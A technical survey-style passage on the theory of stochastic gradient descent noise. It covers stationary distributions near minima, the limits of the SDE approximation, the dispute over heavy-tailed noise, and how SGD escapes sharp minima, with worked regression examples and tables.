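The main limit of the power law is that it holds only within each layer. In a deeper fully connected network on MNIST, the fitted exponent fell from about 1.39 in the first of the four weight matrices that Zhang and colleagues analysed to about 1.11 in the last. When they combined the four matrices into one parameter vector, the points no longer fell on a single line, partly because the curvature couples the layers to each other. The second-moment formula still matched the measured covariance. Computing per-example Hessians takes a lot of compute, so it isn't safe to assume that the same exponents apply to large networks. The looser alignment that Wang and Wu saw in ResNet-38 and VGG-13 is another reason for caution, although they measured whole networks rather than single layers.

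## What the noise does near a minimum

When training comes close to a minimum, the full gradient shrinks and minibatch noise makes up most of each step. With a fixed learning rate, the parameters never settle, because the noise keeps pushing them away from the minimum while the slope pulls them back. If the noise and the loss are simple enough, one can calculate the size and shape of the parameters' distribution around the minimum.

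### From the update to a differential equation

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) use four assumptions to derive a solvable equation from the SGD update.

- The noise is Gaussian with covariance $C/B$. The reason is the central limit theorem, since a minibatch gradient is an average of $B$ independent draws.
- $C$ is constant over the region that the parameters visit.
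- The steps are small enough for a continuous process to stand in for the discrete updates.
- The loss is quadratic in that region and curves upwards in every direction.

Put the minimum at $\theta=0$, so that the gradient is $H\theta$, and count each update as $\eta$ units of time. The stochastic differential equation from the first section then becomes

$$d\theta=-H\theta\,dt+\sqrt{\tfrac{\eta}{B}}\;C^{1/2}\,dW.$$

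This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a spring that pulls it back to the origin. Over a short time $dt$ the spring changes the covariance of the parameters by $-(H\Sigma+\Sigma H)\,dt$, and the noise adds $\frac{\eta}{B}C\,dt$. In the stationary distribution these changes cancel, so

$$H\Sigma+\Sigma H=\frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

The stationary distribution is a Gaussian with this covariance. Writing $h_i$ for the eigenvalues of $H$ and using its eigenvectors as axes, the solution is $\Sigma_{ij}=\frac{\eta}{B}\,C_{ij}/(h_i+h_j)$. The variance along a single eigenvector is therefore $\frac{\eta}{2B}\,C_{ii}/h_i$, the noise variance divided by the curvature, times half the noise scale. Taking the trace of both sides gives the average loss above the minimum:

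$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)=\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{Tr}(C).$$

Mandt and colleagues expect the assumptions to fail early in training, while SGD is still searching, and to hold roughly once it is near a minimum.

### A round cloud in an elongated valley

In the regression with two inputs, $H=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.04)$ and, at the minimum, $C=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $B=10$, the noise scale is 0.01. For comparison, the table gives the result for isotropic noise with the same trace as $C$, which has a variance of 0.505 in each direction before division by the batch size.

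| Noise | Variance of the steep weight | Variance of the flat weight | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibatch noise | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 |
| Isotropic noise, same trace | 0.00063 | 0.063 | 0.0025 |

The valley is a hundred times more curved in one direction than in the other, yet under SGD the parameters form a round cloud. The steep direction has a hundred times the noise variance and a hundred times the restoring force, and these cancel. Whenever $C=cH$, the equation gives $\Sigma=\frac{\eta c}{2B}I$, whatever the curvatures are. Under isotropic noise, the cloud is long and thin because the flat weight has a standard deviation of 0.25, about seven times the 0.035 it has under SGD. This shape is much closer to that of a Bayesian posterior, which is why SGD needs some adjustment to work as a sampler.

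The excess loss is the same in both cases because it depends on $C$ only through the trace. With minibatch noise, 99% of the excess loss comes from the steep weight, while with isotropic noise each weight contributes half. Two runs can therefore have the same training loss while their weights move through very different regions, so we can't tell the two kinds of noise apart from the loss alone.

The cloud is round only if the noise is exactly proportional to the curvature. Under cross-entropy, Zhang and colleagues mostly found that the noise scales as the curvature to the power 1.1 to 1.4. Parameter variance is proportional to the noise divided by the curvature, so it scales as the curvature to the power 0.1 to 0.4. At the upper end, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about six times the parameter variance, and the cloud is widest across the valley. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022),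 in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, also found that the largest eigenvalues of $C$ sometimes differ from those of $H$ by more than a factor of ten, even near minima. They noted that two earlier studies supporting the match had compared only the small eigenvalues.

The steep direction also settles much faster than the flat one. The influence of the starting position along an eigenvector decays over about $1/(\eta h)$ steps, which is 2.5 steps for the steep weight and 250 for the flat one. In a network with many nearly flat directions, training usually stops long before those directions reach their stationary spread.

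### The noise scale and where it fails

In all these formulas the learning rate and the batch size appear only as $\eta/B$. According to *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019), Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded in 2017 that this ratio determines the width of the minima SGD finds. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) lists a 2018 paper by Samuel Smith and Quoc Le among those that preserved the test accuracy of small batches by raising the learning rate to keep the noise scale fixed. Practitioners call this adjustment the linear scaling rule.

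Mandt and colleagues showed that momentum changes the size of the cloud of iterates around the minimum but not its shape. For small steps and a momentum coefficient $m$, the noise scale becomes $\eta/(B(1-m))$, so the common choice $m=0.9$ makes it ten times as large as without momentum.

The more serious failure comes from the size of the steps. Along an eigenvector with curvature $h$ and noise variance $c$, one update multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta h$ and adds noise of variance $\eta^2c/B$. If the variance $s$ is the same before and after the step, then $s=(1-\eta h)^2s+\eta^2c/B$, and

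$$s=\frac{\eta}{2B}\,\frac{c}{h}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\eta h/2}.$$

The last factor corrects exactly for discrete steps. In the example, $\eta h$ is 0.4 for the steep weight, so the factor is 1.25 and the variance rises from 0.00125 to 0.00156. For the flat weight the correction is only 0.2%, so the cloud is slightly longer across the valley than along it. When $\eta h$ reaches 2, each step lands as far beyond the minimum as it started from it, and the variance is infinite.

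This formula still treats $C$ as constant. In regression the errors grow when the weights move away from the minimum, and the noise grows with them. Ziyin and colleagues solved this case exactly for Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Without momentum, and with $M=2I-(1+\tfrac1B)\eta H$, their result is

$$\Sigma=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{B}\right)M^{-1},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\tau}{1-\tau/B},\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Tr}(\eta HM^{-1}).$$

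The matrix $M$ corrects for discrete steps, with an extra $1/B$ from minibatch sampling. $M$ enlarges the cloud mostly in the steep directions. The factor with $\kappa$ enlarges it equally in all directions, because error along any weight raises the loss and so adds noise along every other weight. In the example, the formula gives 0.00165 for the steep weight and 0.00129 for the flat one.

The next table compares the three calculations for the steep weight. The noise scale is 0.01 in every row, so the differential equation gives the same answer throughout.

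| $\eta$ | $B$ | Differential equation | Discrete steps, constant $C$ | Discrete steps, changing $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 | 0.00133 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.00125 | 0.00156 | 0.00165 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 | 0.00781 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.00125 | infinite | infinite |

The linear scaling rule works until $\eta h$ is no longer small, then fails quickly. Reducing the batch size at a fixed learning rate causes a separate problem. With $\eta=0.1$ and $B=1$, the differential equation gives a variance of 0.0125, while the exact formula gives 0.031. The constant-noise formula also predicts a finite variance for any learning rate below 0.5, but when the noise varies with the parameters, the limit is about 0.42 for a batch of 10 and 0.17 for a batch of one.

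### When the equation tracks SGD in real networks

*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proved that the differential equation is a weak approximation of SGD for small learning rates. This means that averages of well-behaved functions of the parameters are close, though individual paths need not be. Under the definition in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024), the largest difference between these averages over a fixed span of training time must be at most a constant times a power of $\eta$. The constant may be large, and a fixed span doesn't cover the stationary distribution, so the theorem doesn't establish that the approximation is good at the learning rates people use.

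A stochastic differential equation may also need to match more than the mean and covariance of each step. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) argues that it should reproduce the geometric form of the noise, especially on a finite data set, where the noise is degenerate. In least squares, the gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input, so when there are fewer examples than weights, the noise never moves the weights in some directions.

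Testing the equation on a network looks hopeless at first, because simulating it directly takes a full gradient and a noise covariance at each of many tiny steps. Li and colleagues found a cheaper way. Their method, SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient), replaces each SGD step with $l$ smaller steps of size $\eta/l$. Each small step draws two independent minibatches and combines their losses with weights

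$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-\sqrt{2l-1}}{2}.$$

The weights sum to 1, which preserves the average gradient, and their squares sum to $l$, which multiplies the noise covariance by $l$. The larger noise offsets the smaller steps, so the differential equation is the same for every $l$. The method is ordinary SGD when $l=1$, and it provably converges to the equation as $l$ grows.

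They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with values of $l$ up to 32. With a batch of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves were nearly the same for all $l$, so SGD behaved much like the differential equation. With a batch of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD's. The first result is good evidence that the equation can describe training at practical learning rates, but it assumes the curves had converged by $l=32$, because nobody solved the equation itself for comparison.

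Li and colleagues also derived a warning sign for networks with normalisation layers, in which rescaling the weights leaves the output unchanged. Let $r$ be the ratio of the squared full gradient to the total variance of the minibatch noise, both averaged after the loss has levelled off. If $r$ exceeds 1, SGD and the equation must disagree by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$ in the size of the weights, the gradient or the noise. The same ratio appears in the one-dimensional calculation above, where the correction factor $1/(1-\eta h/2)$ equals $1+r$. For the steep weight in the example, $r$ is 0.25 and the factor is 1.25.

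The same measurement predicts where the linear scaling rule stops working. With the same tolerance, the rule fails once the batch has grown by a factor of more than $2(1+1/r)$, and one run with a small batch is enough to estimate $r$. In experiments on three networks, this condition for failure was close to exact. However, the rule can hold even when the equation fails. Li and colleagues constructed a case in which the rule holds for every learning rate and batch size while SGD stays far from the equation.

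### Why the gradient points the wrong way

Step size also explains why the loss can keep falling without updates along the directions that contain most of the gradient. Late in training, most of the gradient lies along the few eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues. When Song and colleagues restricted the updates to these directions in 2024, the loss stopped falling, but it kept falling when they restricted the updates to the remaining directions.

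Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analysed this for a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise of fixed covariance. They divide the eigenvectors into a dominant group with high curvature and a bulk group with low curvature, and define alignment as the dominant group's share of the squared gradient. For a single eigenvector with gradient $g$, the average squared gradient after one step is

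$$(1-\eta h)^2g^2+\eta^2h^2\,\frac{c}{B}.$$

Small steps shrink the gradient fastest along steep directions, so alignment falls. With larger steps, the noise term, which grows with $h^2$, rebuilds the gradient faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so alignment rises. Deng and colleagues derive a critical step size between these regimes, which changes as the parameters move. When alignment is already very high, it falls on average whatever the step size. With a constant step size and a distant starting point, alignment therefore falls at first and later stabilises near 1 if the gap between the steep and flat groups is large.

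To see why the steep steps stop helping, take the expected change in the loss along one eigenvector. It is negative only if

$$\eta<\frac{2}{h}\cdot\frac{g^2}{g^2+c/B}.$$

In the regression example, suppose the steep weight has reached its stationary spread and the flat weight is still off by 1. The squared gradient is about 0.025 along the steep weight and 0.0016 along the flat one, so the steep weight accounts for 94% of the total. The condition for the steep weight is $\eta<0.1$, and the learning rate is 0.1, so steps along it make no progress on average. The limit for the flat weight is about 30, so all the progress comes from the 6% of the squared gradient along that weight.

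Deng and colleagues assume in their theorems that the number of dimensions goes to infinity while the dominant group stays a fixed fraction of the total, but networks have only a few dominant eigenvalues. The one-dimensional condition does not need this assumption, and it already explains what Song and colleagues observed.

### Circulating currents

Even under a stationary distribution, the parameters may have a preferred direction of travel. In thermal equilibrium, as under Langevin dynamics, movement from any region to another is exactly as frequent as movement back. Anisotropic noise generally breaks this balance. For the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the average velocity of the probability flow at a point $\theta$ is

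$$v(\theta)=\tfrac12(\Sigma H-H\Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1}\theta,$$

which is zero everywhere only if $\Sigma$ and $H$ share their eigenvectors, and that happens only if $C$ and $H$ do. If they don't, the flow goes round and round on ellipses of equal probability.

The regression example has no currents, since both matrices are diagonal. Rotating the minibatch noise by 45 degrees without changing its strength gives the two weights variances of 0.00063 and 0.063, the same as for isotropic noise. But the weights then have a correlation of 0.19, and the average flow completes a loop in about 160 steps. The excess loss is still 0.0025, so the loss curve would not show that the parameters were circulating.

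Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, developed this view for deep networks. They write the stationary density as $\exp(-2B\Phi/\eta)$, where $\Phi$ is called the potential. If the noise is isotropic and constant, $\Phi$ is the loss up to a scale factor. Otherwise it is a different function. In the regression example, the loss is $2\theta_1^2+0.02\theta_2^2$ above its minimum, while the potential is $2\theta_1^2+2\theta_2^2$. SGD therefore behaves there like Langevin dynamics on a function with equal curvature in both directions. The loss and the potential still have the same minimiser in this example. If $C$ varies with the parameters, Chaudhari and Soatto show that the most likely parameter values shift away from the minima of the loss by an amount that grows with $\eta/B$.

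Some of their claims go further than this supports. They state that any non-isotropic noise produces currents, but their result for a quadratic loss gives none when $C$ and $H$ share eigenvectors, as in the example. To show how strong the effect can be, they simulate a system that circles a saddle point instead of settling in either of two minima. But they build it by adding a rotating force to the gradient of $\Phi$, and the combined force is not the gradient of any loss function, so the simulation shows what currents can do in principle but not how SGD behaves.

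Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small fully connected network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 epochs and recorded the weights after each. The weights stayed correlated over very long times, and a frequency analysis of their changes found slow components that a pure random walk would not have. The long correlations are weak evidence of currents, since an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process without currents also stays correlated for a long time in flat directions. The slow components are somewhat better evidence, but they are broad bands rather than sharp peaks, which Chaudhari and Soatto attribute to nonlinearity. Currents probably exist in most networks, because Zhang and colleagues found that $C$ and $H$ don't share all their eigenvectors. It is much less clear how strong the currents are or whether they matter for the final model. Huang and Deng describe an argument that they help SGD explore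 wide valleys, and note that most rigorous work on the subject still relies on the differential equation.

### The dispute over heavy tails

The Gaussian assumption has caused the longest argument. The central limit theorem requires the terms in an average to have finite variance. If the variance is infinite, a generalised version of the theorem gives $\alpha$-stable distributions as the limit. Their tail index $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 2, where 2 is the Gaussian case and smaller values mean heavier tails. For $\alpha<2$, the density falls off as $1/|x|^{1+\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1.5$, errors above ten times a given large size are only about 30 times rarer than errors above that size.

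Şimşekli and colleagues estimated the tail index of the noise for fully connected and convolutional networks on three image data sets. They reported strongly non-Gaussian noise in every configuration, and larger batches hardly changed this. They proposed replacing the Brownian motion in the differential equation with a Lévy process, which makes occasional jumps. This would change how SGD leaves a minimum.

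A finite training set has finitely many possible minibatches, so at fixed parameters the noise has finite variance, and the $\alpha$-stable model can at best approximate it over some range of sizes. Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues later pointed out, in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2019), that the estimator used to measure the index is right only if the data are $\alpha$-stable, and that it treats the noise in different parameters as independent draws from a single distribution.

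Anisotropy badly violates that assumption. If every parameter has Gaussian noise but the variances range over many orders of magnitude, the pooled distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. An estimator that pools the parameters therefore indicates heavy tails even though no individual parameter's noise has them. Li and colleagues proved that the method can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian.

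Panigrahi and colleagues avoided pooling. At intervals during training, they drew 1,000 independent minibatches, projected the noise vectors onto 1,000 random directions, and ran standard tests of Gaussianity on each direction. For an 18-layer residual network, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training at a batch size of 4,096, only at the beginning at 256, and never at 32. Other architectures gave similar results. They argue that even the small-batch noise is unlikely to be $\alpha$-stable, because averaging $\alpha$-stable variables preserves the tail index, so the larger batches would have shown the same tail index.

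Xie and colleagues distinguished how gradient values are distributed across parameters from how they are distributed across minibatches. They froze a small convolutional network with 62,006 parameters and computed 5,000 minibatch gradients with a batch size of 100. Within a single gradient, the values across the parameters followed a power law in 82% of cases on CIFAR-10 and a Gaussian in 0.3%. Across minibatches, the values of a single parameter passed the Gaussian test for 67% of the parameters and the power-law test for none. The heavy tails across parameters come from the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law, with the $k$-th largest proportional to about $k^{-1.3}$ in this network.

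That resolves much of the disagreement, but the noise still isn't fully Gaussian. A third of the parameters failed the test at a batch size of 100, and the pass rate stayed well below 95% even at 1,000. To see whether the remaining difference matters, Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SGD, and again with full gradients plus Gaussian noise whose covariance matched that of the SGD noise at every step. Test accuracy was 89.4% with SGD, 89.3% with the Gaussian noise and 75.5% with no noise. On this task at least, the covariance seems to capture what is important about the noise.

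The parameters can also develop heavy tails when the noise in each gradient is well behaved. The example in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) is a regression with one weight, a batch of one, a learning rate of 0.5 and standard normal data. Each update multiplies the weight by $1-\tfrac12x^2$, where $x$ is the current input, and adds a random term. This factor is usually below 1 in size, so the weight shrinks, but an input larger than 2 in size makes it grow, and several such inputs in a row produce a spike. The weight ends up with a power-law distribution with an index of about 2.9, so its variance is finite but its third moment is not. The constant-$C$ assumption removes this effect because it leaves out the random factor. Larger batches and smaller learning rates make the spikes much rarer.

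Studies of language models have reopened the question of whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026), a study of the Muon optimiser, pretrained a 70-million-parameter model on 1.4 billion tokens of web text and found gradient noise consistent with a tail index of about 1.5. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy tails in another small language model, but it estimates the index with the method of Şimşekli and colleagues, so the earlier objections to that method apply. It also found that the size of the noise grew in proportion to the size of the gradient, which is further evidence against a constant $C$. Huang and Deng mention that the heavy tails in language models could instead arise because a few words are very common and most are very rare. If so, the tails come from the text and not from SGD, and the Gaussian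 results for image networks don't carry over to language models.

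## Escape from sharp minima

The calculations so far treat a minimum as a bowl whose sides rise forever, so the parameters wander around it but never leave. A valley in a real loss surface has edges, and a run of gradient errors in the same direction can push the parameters over one. If this happens more easily in sharp valleys than in flat ones, minibatch noise will steer training towards flat minima, which is how Keskar and colleagues explained the large-batch results. Formal versions of this idea differ mainly in how they model the noise, and their predicted escape times range from a few steps to longer than any training run.

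### The first steps away from a minimum

Zhu and colleagues start SGD exactly at a minimum and calculate how fast the average loss rises. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for stochastic processes, gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[L]=-\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{\eta}{2B}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Tr}(HC)].$$

The gradient is zero at the minimum, so only the noise term matters at first, and after a short time $t$ the loss has risen by about

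$$\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta}{B}\,\mathrm{Tr}(HC).$$

Zhu and colleagues include $\eta/B$ in the covariance, so their version is $\frac t2\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$ is the sum of curvature times noise variance over the eigenvectors of $H$. For a fixed total amount of noise, it is largest when all the noise lies along the sharpest direction.

The effect can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 directions, one with curvature 1 and the rest with curvature 0.001, and the noise has total variance 1. Noise entirely along the sharp direction gives $\mathrm{Tr}(HC)=1$. Isotropic noise has variance 0.001 in each direction and gives about 0.002, which is 500 times smaller. Noise with variance proportional to the curvature gives about 0.5, because the 999 flat directions together receive half of the variance. This is still about 250 times the isotropic value.

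Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that, for a model with $D$ parameters, the advantage of aligned noise over isotropic noise grows like $D^{2d-1}$ if all but a few Hessian eigenvalues are below $D^{-d}$ times the largest, where $d$ is between ½ and 1. They measured this advantage in three small two-class networks with 32, 128 and 512 hidden units, and it grew with the width.

However, $\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$ describes only the start. For a quadratic loss and constant noise, Zhu and colleagues also give the rise in loss at any later time,

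$$\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[(I-e^{-2Ht})\,C\right].$$

As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes and the expression tends to $\frac{\eta}{4B}\mathrm{Tr}(C)$, the stationary excess loss from the previous section, which doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. The table gives the rise in loss for the example with 1,000 directions, as a fraction of this final value. With a learning rate of 0.1, $t=1$ is 10 steps.

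| Time $t$ | All noise in the sharp direction | Noise proportional to curvature | Isotropic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Aligned noise therefore raises the loss sooner but not higher. Whether this helps SGD escape depends on how long it stays near the minimum.

Zhu and colleagues relate the average rise in loss to escape through Markov's inequality, by which the chance of a rise of at least $\delta$ is at most the average rise divided by $\delta$. This bounds the chance of escape only from above, so a large average rise doesn't show that escape is likely.

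The average excess loss understates one advantage of concentrated noise, because the loss fluctuates more relative to its average. In the stationary distribution, if all the excess loss is in the sharp direction, it exceeds five times its average about 2.5% of the time. Under isotropic noise, a thousand directions share the excess loss and their fluctuations largely cancel, so it almost never reaches even 1.5 times its average. However, noise confined to the sharp direction cannot cause escape through an exit that lies in a different direction.

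Zhu and colleagues built a two-parameter loss with one sharp and one flat minimum, both global, and started 100 runs of 500 steps in the sharp one. Runs with noise along the top Hessian eigenvector reached the flat minimum most often. Runs with the full SGD covariance, or with a covariance proportional to $H$, reached it far more often than runs with isotropic noise of the same total size. Because the runs were short, they mostly tested escape speed, for which the formula does predict an advantage.

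In a small network, they also found that $\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$ fell by a factor of about ten million during training with SGD, and concluded that SGD had reached minima that are almost impossible to leave. But $C$ shrinks with the loss, so $\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$ would fall a long way even if the curvature stayed the same. The drop is good evidence that the noise has died down and weak evidence that the minimum is flat. (They also compared the test accuracy of networks trained with different kinds of noise, which is a separate question.)

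### Crossing a barrier

To leave a valley for good, the parameters must get over a barrier, and the easiest way is through the lowest pass, a saddle point. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out the average time for this in 1940, for a particle that thermal noise jostles at temperature $T$. In one dimension it is

$$\tau=\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{h_a|h_b|}}\;e^{\Delta L/T},$$

where $\Delta L$ is the height of the barrier, $h_a$ is the curvature at the minimum and $h_b$ is the negative curvature at the saddle. The height appears in the exponent, but the curvature appears only in the factor in front. Isotropic noise therefore favours flat valleys only mildly.

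Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, an earlier work by the lead author of *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, adapted this to SGD. Along a direction with noise variance $c$, SGD has a temperature of $\eta c/2B$. They take $C=H$, so the temperature along a direction with curvature $h$ is $\eta h/2B$, and a sharp valley is hotter than a flat one. Their escape time is

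$$\tau=\frac{2\pi}{|h_b|}\exp\!\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{h_a}+\frac{1-s}{|h_b|}\right)\right],$$

where $h_a$ and $h_b$ are now the curvatures along the escape direction. The number $s$, between 0 and 1, reflects how much of the climb belongs to the region around the minimum and how much to the region around the saddle.

For example, suppose $\eta=0.1$, $B=10$, the barrier is 0.05 high, and the curvature has size 1 at both the minimum and the saddle. The exponent is 10, and the average escape takes about 1.4 million steps. With a curvature of 2 in both places, the exponent is 5 and escape takes about 4,700 steps, about 300 times fewer. Under isotropic noise at a fixed temperature, the same change in curvature would only halve the time. Doubling the batch size at curvature 1 raises the exponent to 20 and makes escape 22,000 times slower. Xie and colleagues conclude that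 SGD favours flat minima exponentially, and that large-batch training gets stuck because no practical run is long enough for it to escape.

The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic near both the minimum and the saddle, that the parameters settle into a local equilibrium before they leave, and that the noise is weak compared with the barrier. These assumptions are standard in the physics of escape, but they limit the theory to rare, slow escapes. The derivation also assumes $C=H$ at every value of the loss. Xie and colleagues checked this relation on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits and found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the two matrices. However, the relation fails for a classifier that has fitted all its labels confidently, as the earlier two-class calculation showed.

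They tested the predicted escape times by simulating escapes on a ten-dimensional test function and in small networks on four data sets, repeating each setting 100 times. They varied the sharpness by rescaling the parameters, which multiplies the Hessian by a factor $k$ without changing barrier heights. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in the batch size, in $1/\eta$ and in $1/k$, as the formula predicts, with correlations above 0.99 on the test function. These experiments are good evidence that the escape time depends on sharpness and noise scale through an exponent, but a theory with a different noise model predicts the same three linear relationships.

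### Noise that grows during the climb

For squared loss, the noise is roughly $C\approx2L\,H$, so it grows as the parameters climb out of a valley. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, worked out what this does to the escape rate. In the differential equation for SGD, the strength of the noise now depends on the position, which makes the standard theory hard to use. They remove the difficulty by changing the clock. If a new time $\tau$ runs at a speed proportional to the current loss, so that $d\tau=L\,dt$, the equation becomes

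$$d\theta=-\nabla\log L\;d\tau+\sqrt{\tfrac{2\eta}{B}H}\;dW.$$

The noise is now constant, but the parameters move on the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. The standard theory applies again, with a barrier of $\log L_s-\log L_*$, where $L_*$ is the loss at the minimum and $L_s$ the loss at the saddle. The escape rate is

$$\kappa\approx\frac{\sqrt{h_a|h_b|}}{2\pi}\left(\frac{L_s}{L_*}\right)^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta h_a}+1-\frac n2\right)},$$

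where $n$ is the number of directions with substantial curvature. The rate is a power law in the ratio of the two losses, while in the theory with constant noise it is an exponential in their difference.

The next table shows how much this matters when the barrier is 0.09 high and $B/\eta h_a$ is 10. The last two columns give the main factor in the escape rate, without the smaller corrections. In one, the noise is fixed at its value at the minimum, and in the other it grows with the loss.

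| Loss at the minimum | Loss at the saddle | Constant noise | Growing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.00012 | 0.0016 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | $10^{-39}$ | $10^{-10}$ |

When the barrier is low compared with the loss at the minimum, the noise hardly changes during the climb, so theories with constant noise and with loss-dependent noise agree. When the barrier is high, the noise is much stronger during most of the climb than at the bottom, so the constant-noise theory greatly underestimates the escape rate. At a minimum with zero loss, the noise vanishes and SGD can't leave, but, as Mori and colleagues point out, the constant-noise theory wrongly predicts a positive escape rate.

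The power law also predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is linear in $B$, $1/\eta$ and $1/h_a$, so the experiments of Xie and colleagues can't distinguish between the theories. A test would have to vary the loss at the minimum and the loss at the saddle separately.

Mori and colleagues did the closest thing to this. They measured how long SGD takes to reach a given multiple of its starting loss, because in a network it is hard to tell when the parameters have crossed a barrier. In linear regression, the time followed the predicted power law in this multiple and depended on the number of dimensions as predicted. They then trained a network with ten hidden units on 10,000 handwritten digits, labelled odd or even, until the loss settled at about 0.035, and restarted it with a batch of 10 and various learning rates. The times, averaged over 100 runs, again followed power laws. The exponents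 matched the theory for $h_a=95.6$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and $n=9$. They estimated from the Hessian that $n$ was around 10 and chose 9 because it fitted best, so the match is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. The experiment also tests only how SGD climbs to a higher loss within a valley, not how it crosses a barrier into another.

Their formula has another consequence. A minimum with many steep directions is unstable, because there is so much more room at high loss that the parameters spend their time there. The condition for stability is

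$$n<2\left(\frac{B}{\eta h_a}+1\right),$$

which Mori and colleagues read as a bias towards minima with few steep directions. In their own network, with $n=9$ and a batch of 10, this limit would come into force at a learning rate of about 0.030. Plain gradient descent already diverges at $2/h_a$, which is 0.021, so the limit would matter only with smaller batches.

The theory's main weakness is that it depends on the strength of the noise. If the noise is only a fraction $\mu$ of $2L\,H$, the exponent $B/\eta h_a$ becomes $B/\mu\eta h_a$. With the alignment factor of about 0.01 that Wu and colleagues measured for ResNets, the exponent would be a hundred times larger, and escape over any sizeable barrier would be impossible in practice. Mori and colleagues found that the total noise in two networks fell in proportion to the loss late in training, but this doesn't determine the constant of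 proportionality.

### Minima too sharp to hold SGD

Barrier-crossing theories describe minima that the parameters usually stay near but occasionally escape. SGD cannot stay near some minima at all. At a minimum with zero loss there is no gradient noise, but a small displacement of the parameters makes the loss positive and brings the noise back. The noise then displaces the parameters further, which increases both the loss and the noise. The learning rate, batch size and curvature determine whether the gradient pulls the parameters back or this feedback drives them away.

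Wu and colleagues call a zero-loss minimum linearly stable if, in the linear approximation to SGD around it, the expected loss never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value. They prove for squared loss that a stable minimum must satisfy

$$\|H\|_F\le\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu}},$$

where $\|H\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm and $\mu$ is a lower bound on the alignment factor near the minimum. (The abstract of their paper prints a different power of $\eta$.)

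The proof takes only a few lines. The expected loss after a step is the part due to the full gradient, which can't be negative, plus the part due to the noise, which is $\frac{\eta^2}{2B}\mathrm{Tr}(HC)$. Dropping the first part and using the definition of $\mu$, by which $\mathrm{Tr}(HC)\ge2\mu L\|H\|_F^2$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{t+1})]\;\ge\;\frac{\eta^2\mu}{B}\,\|H\|_F^2\;\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)].$$

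If the factor in front exceeds 1, the expected loss grows at least geometrically, so the minimum is unstable. Requiring the factor to be at most 1 gives the bound.

The same inequality gives the speed of escape. With a factor of 2, it takes 20 steps for the expected loss to grow from one millionth to about 1. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the height to climb, and Wu and colleagues criticise the barrier-crossing theories because the escape times they predict grow far faster. They also show that fast escape requires the feedback. If the noise stays bounded, and the learning rate is small enough for gradient descent itself to be stable, the expected loss rises at most linearly with the number of steps.

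The shape of the noise also matters. For isotropic noise with the same total variance, the argument only limits the trace of $H$ to $\sqrt{pB}/\eta$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, and this limit is very loose in large networks. In the example with 1,000 directions and a batch of one, noise proportional to the curvature makes the minimum unstable once the learning rate exceeds about 1. The corresponding limit for isotropic noise is about 16, well above the learning rate of 2 at which gradient descent diverges even without noise.

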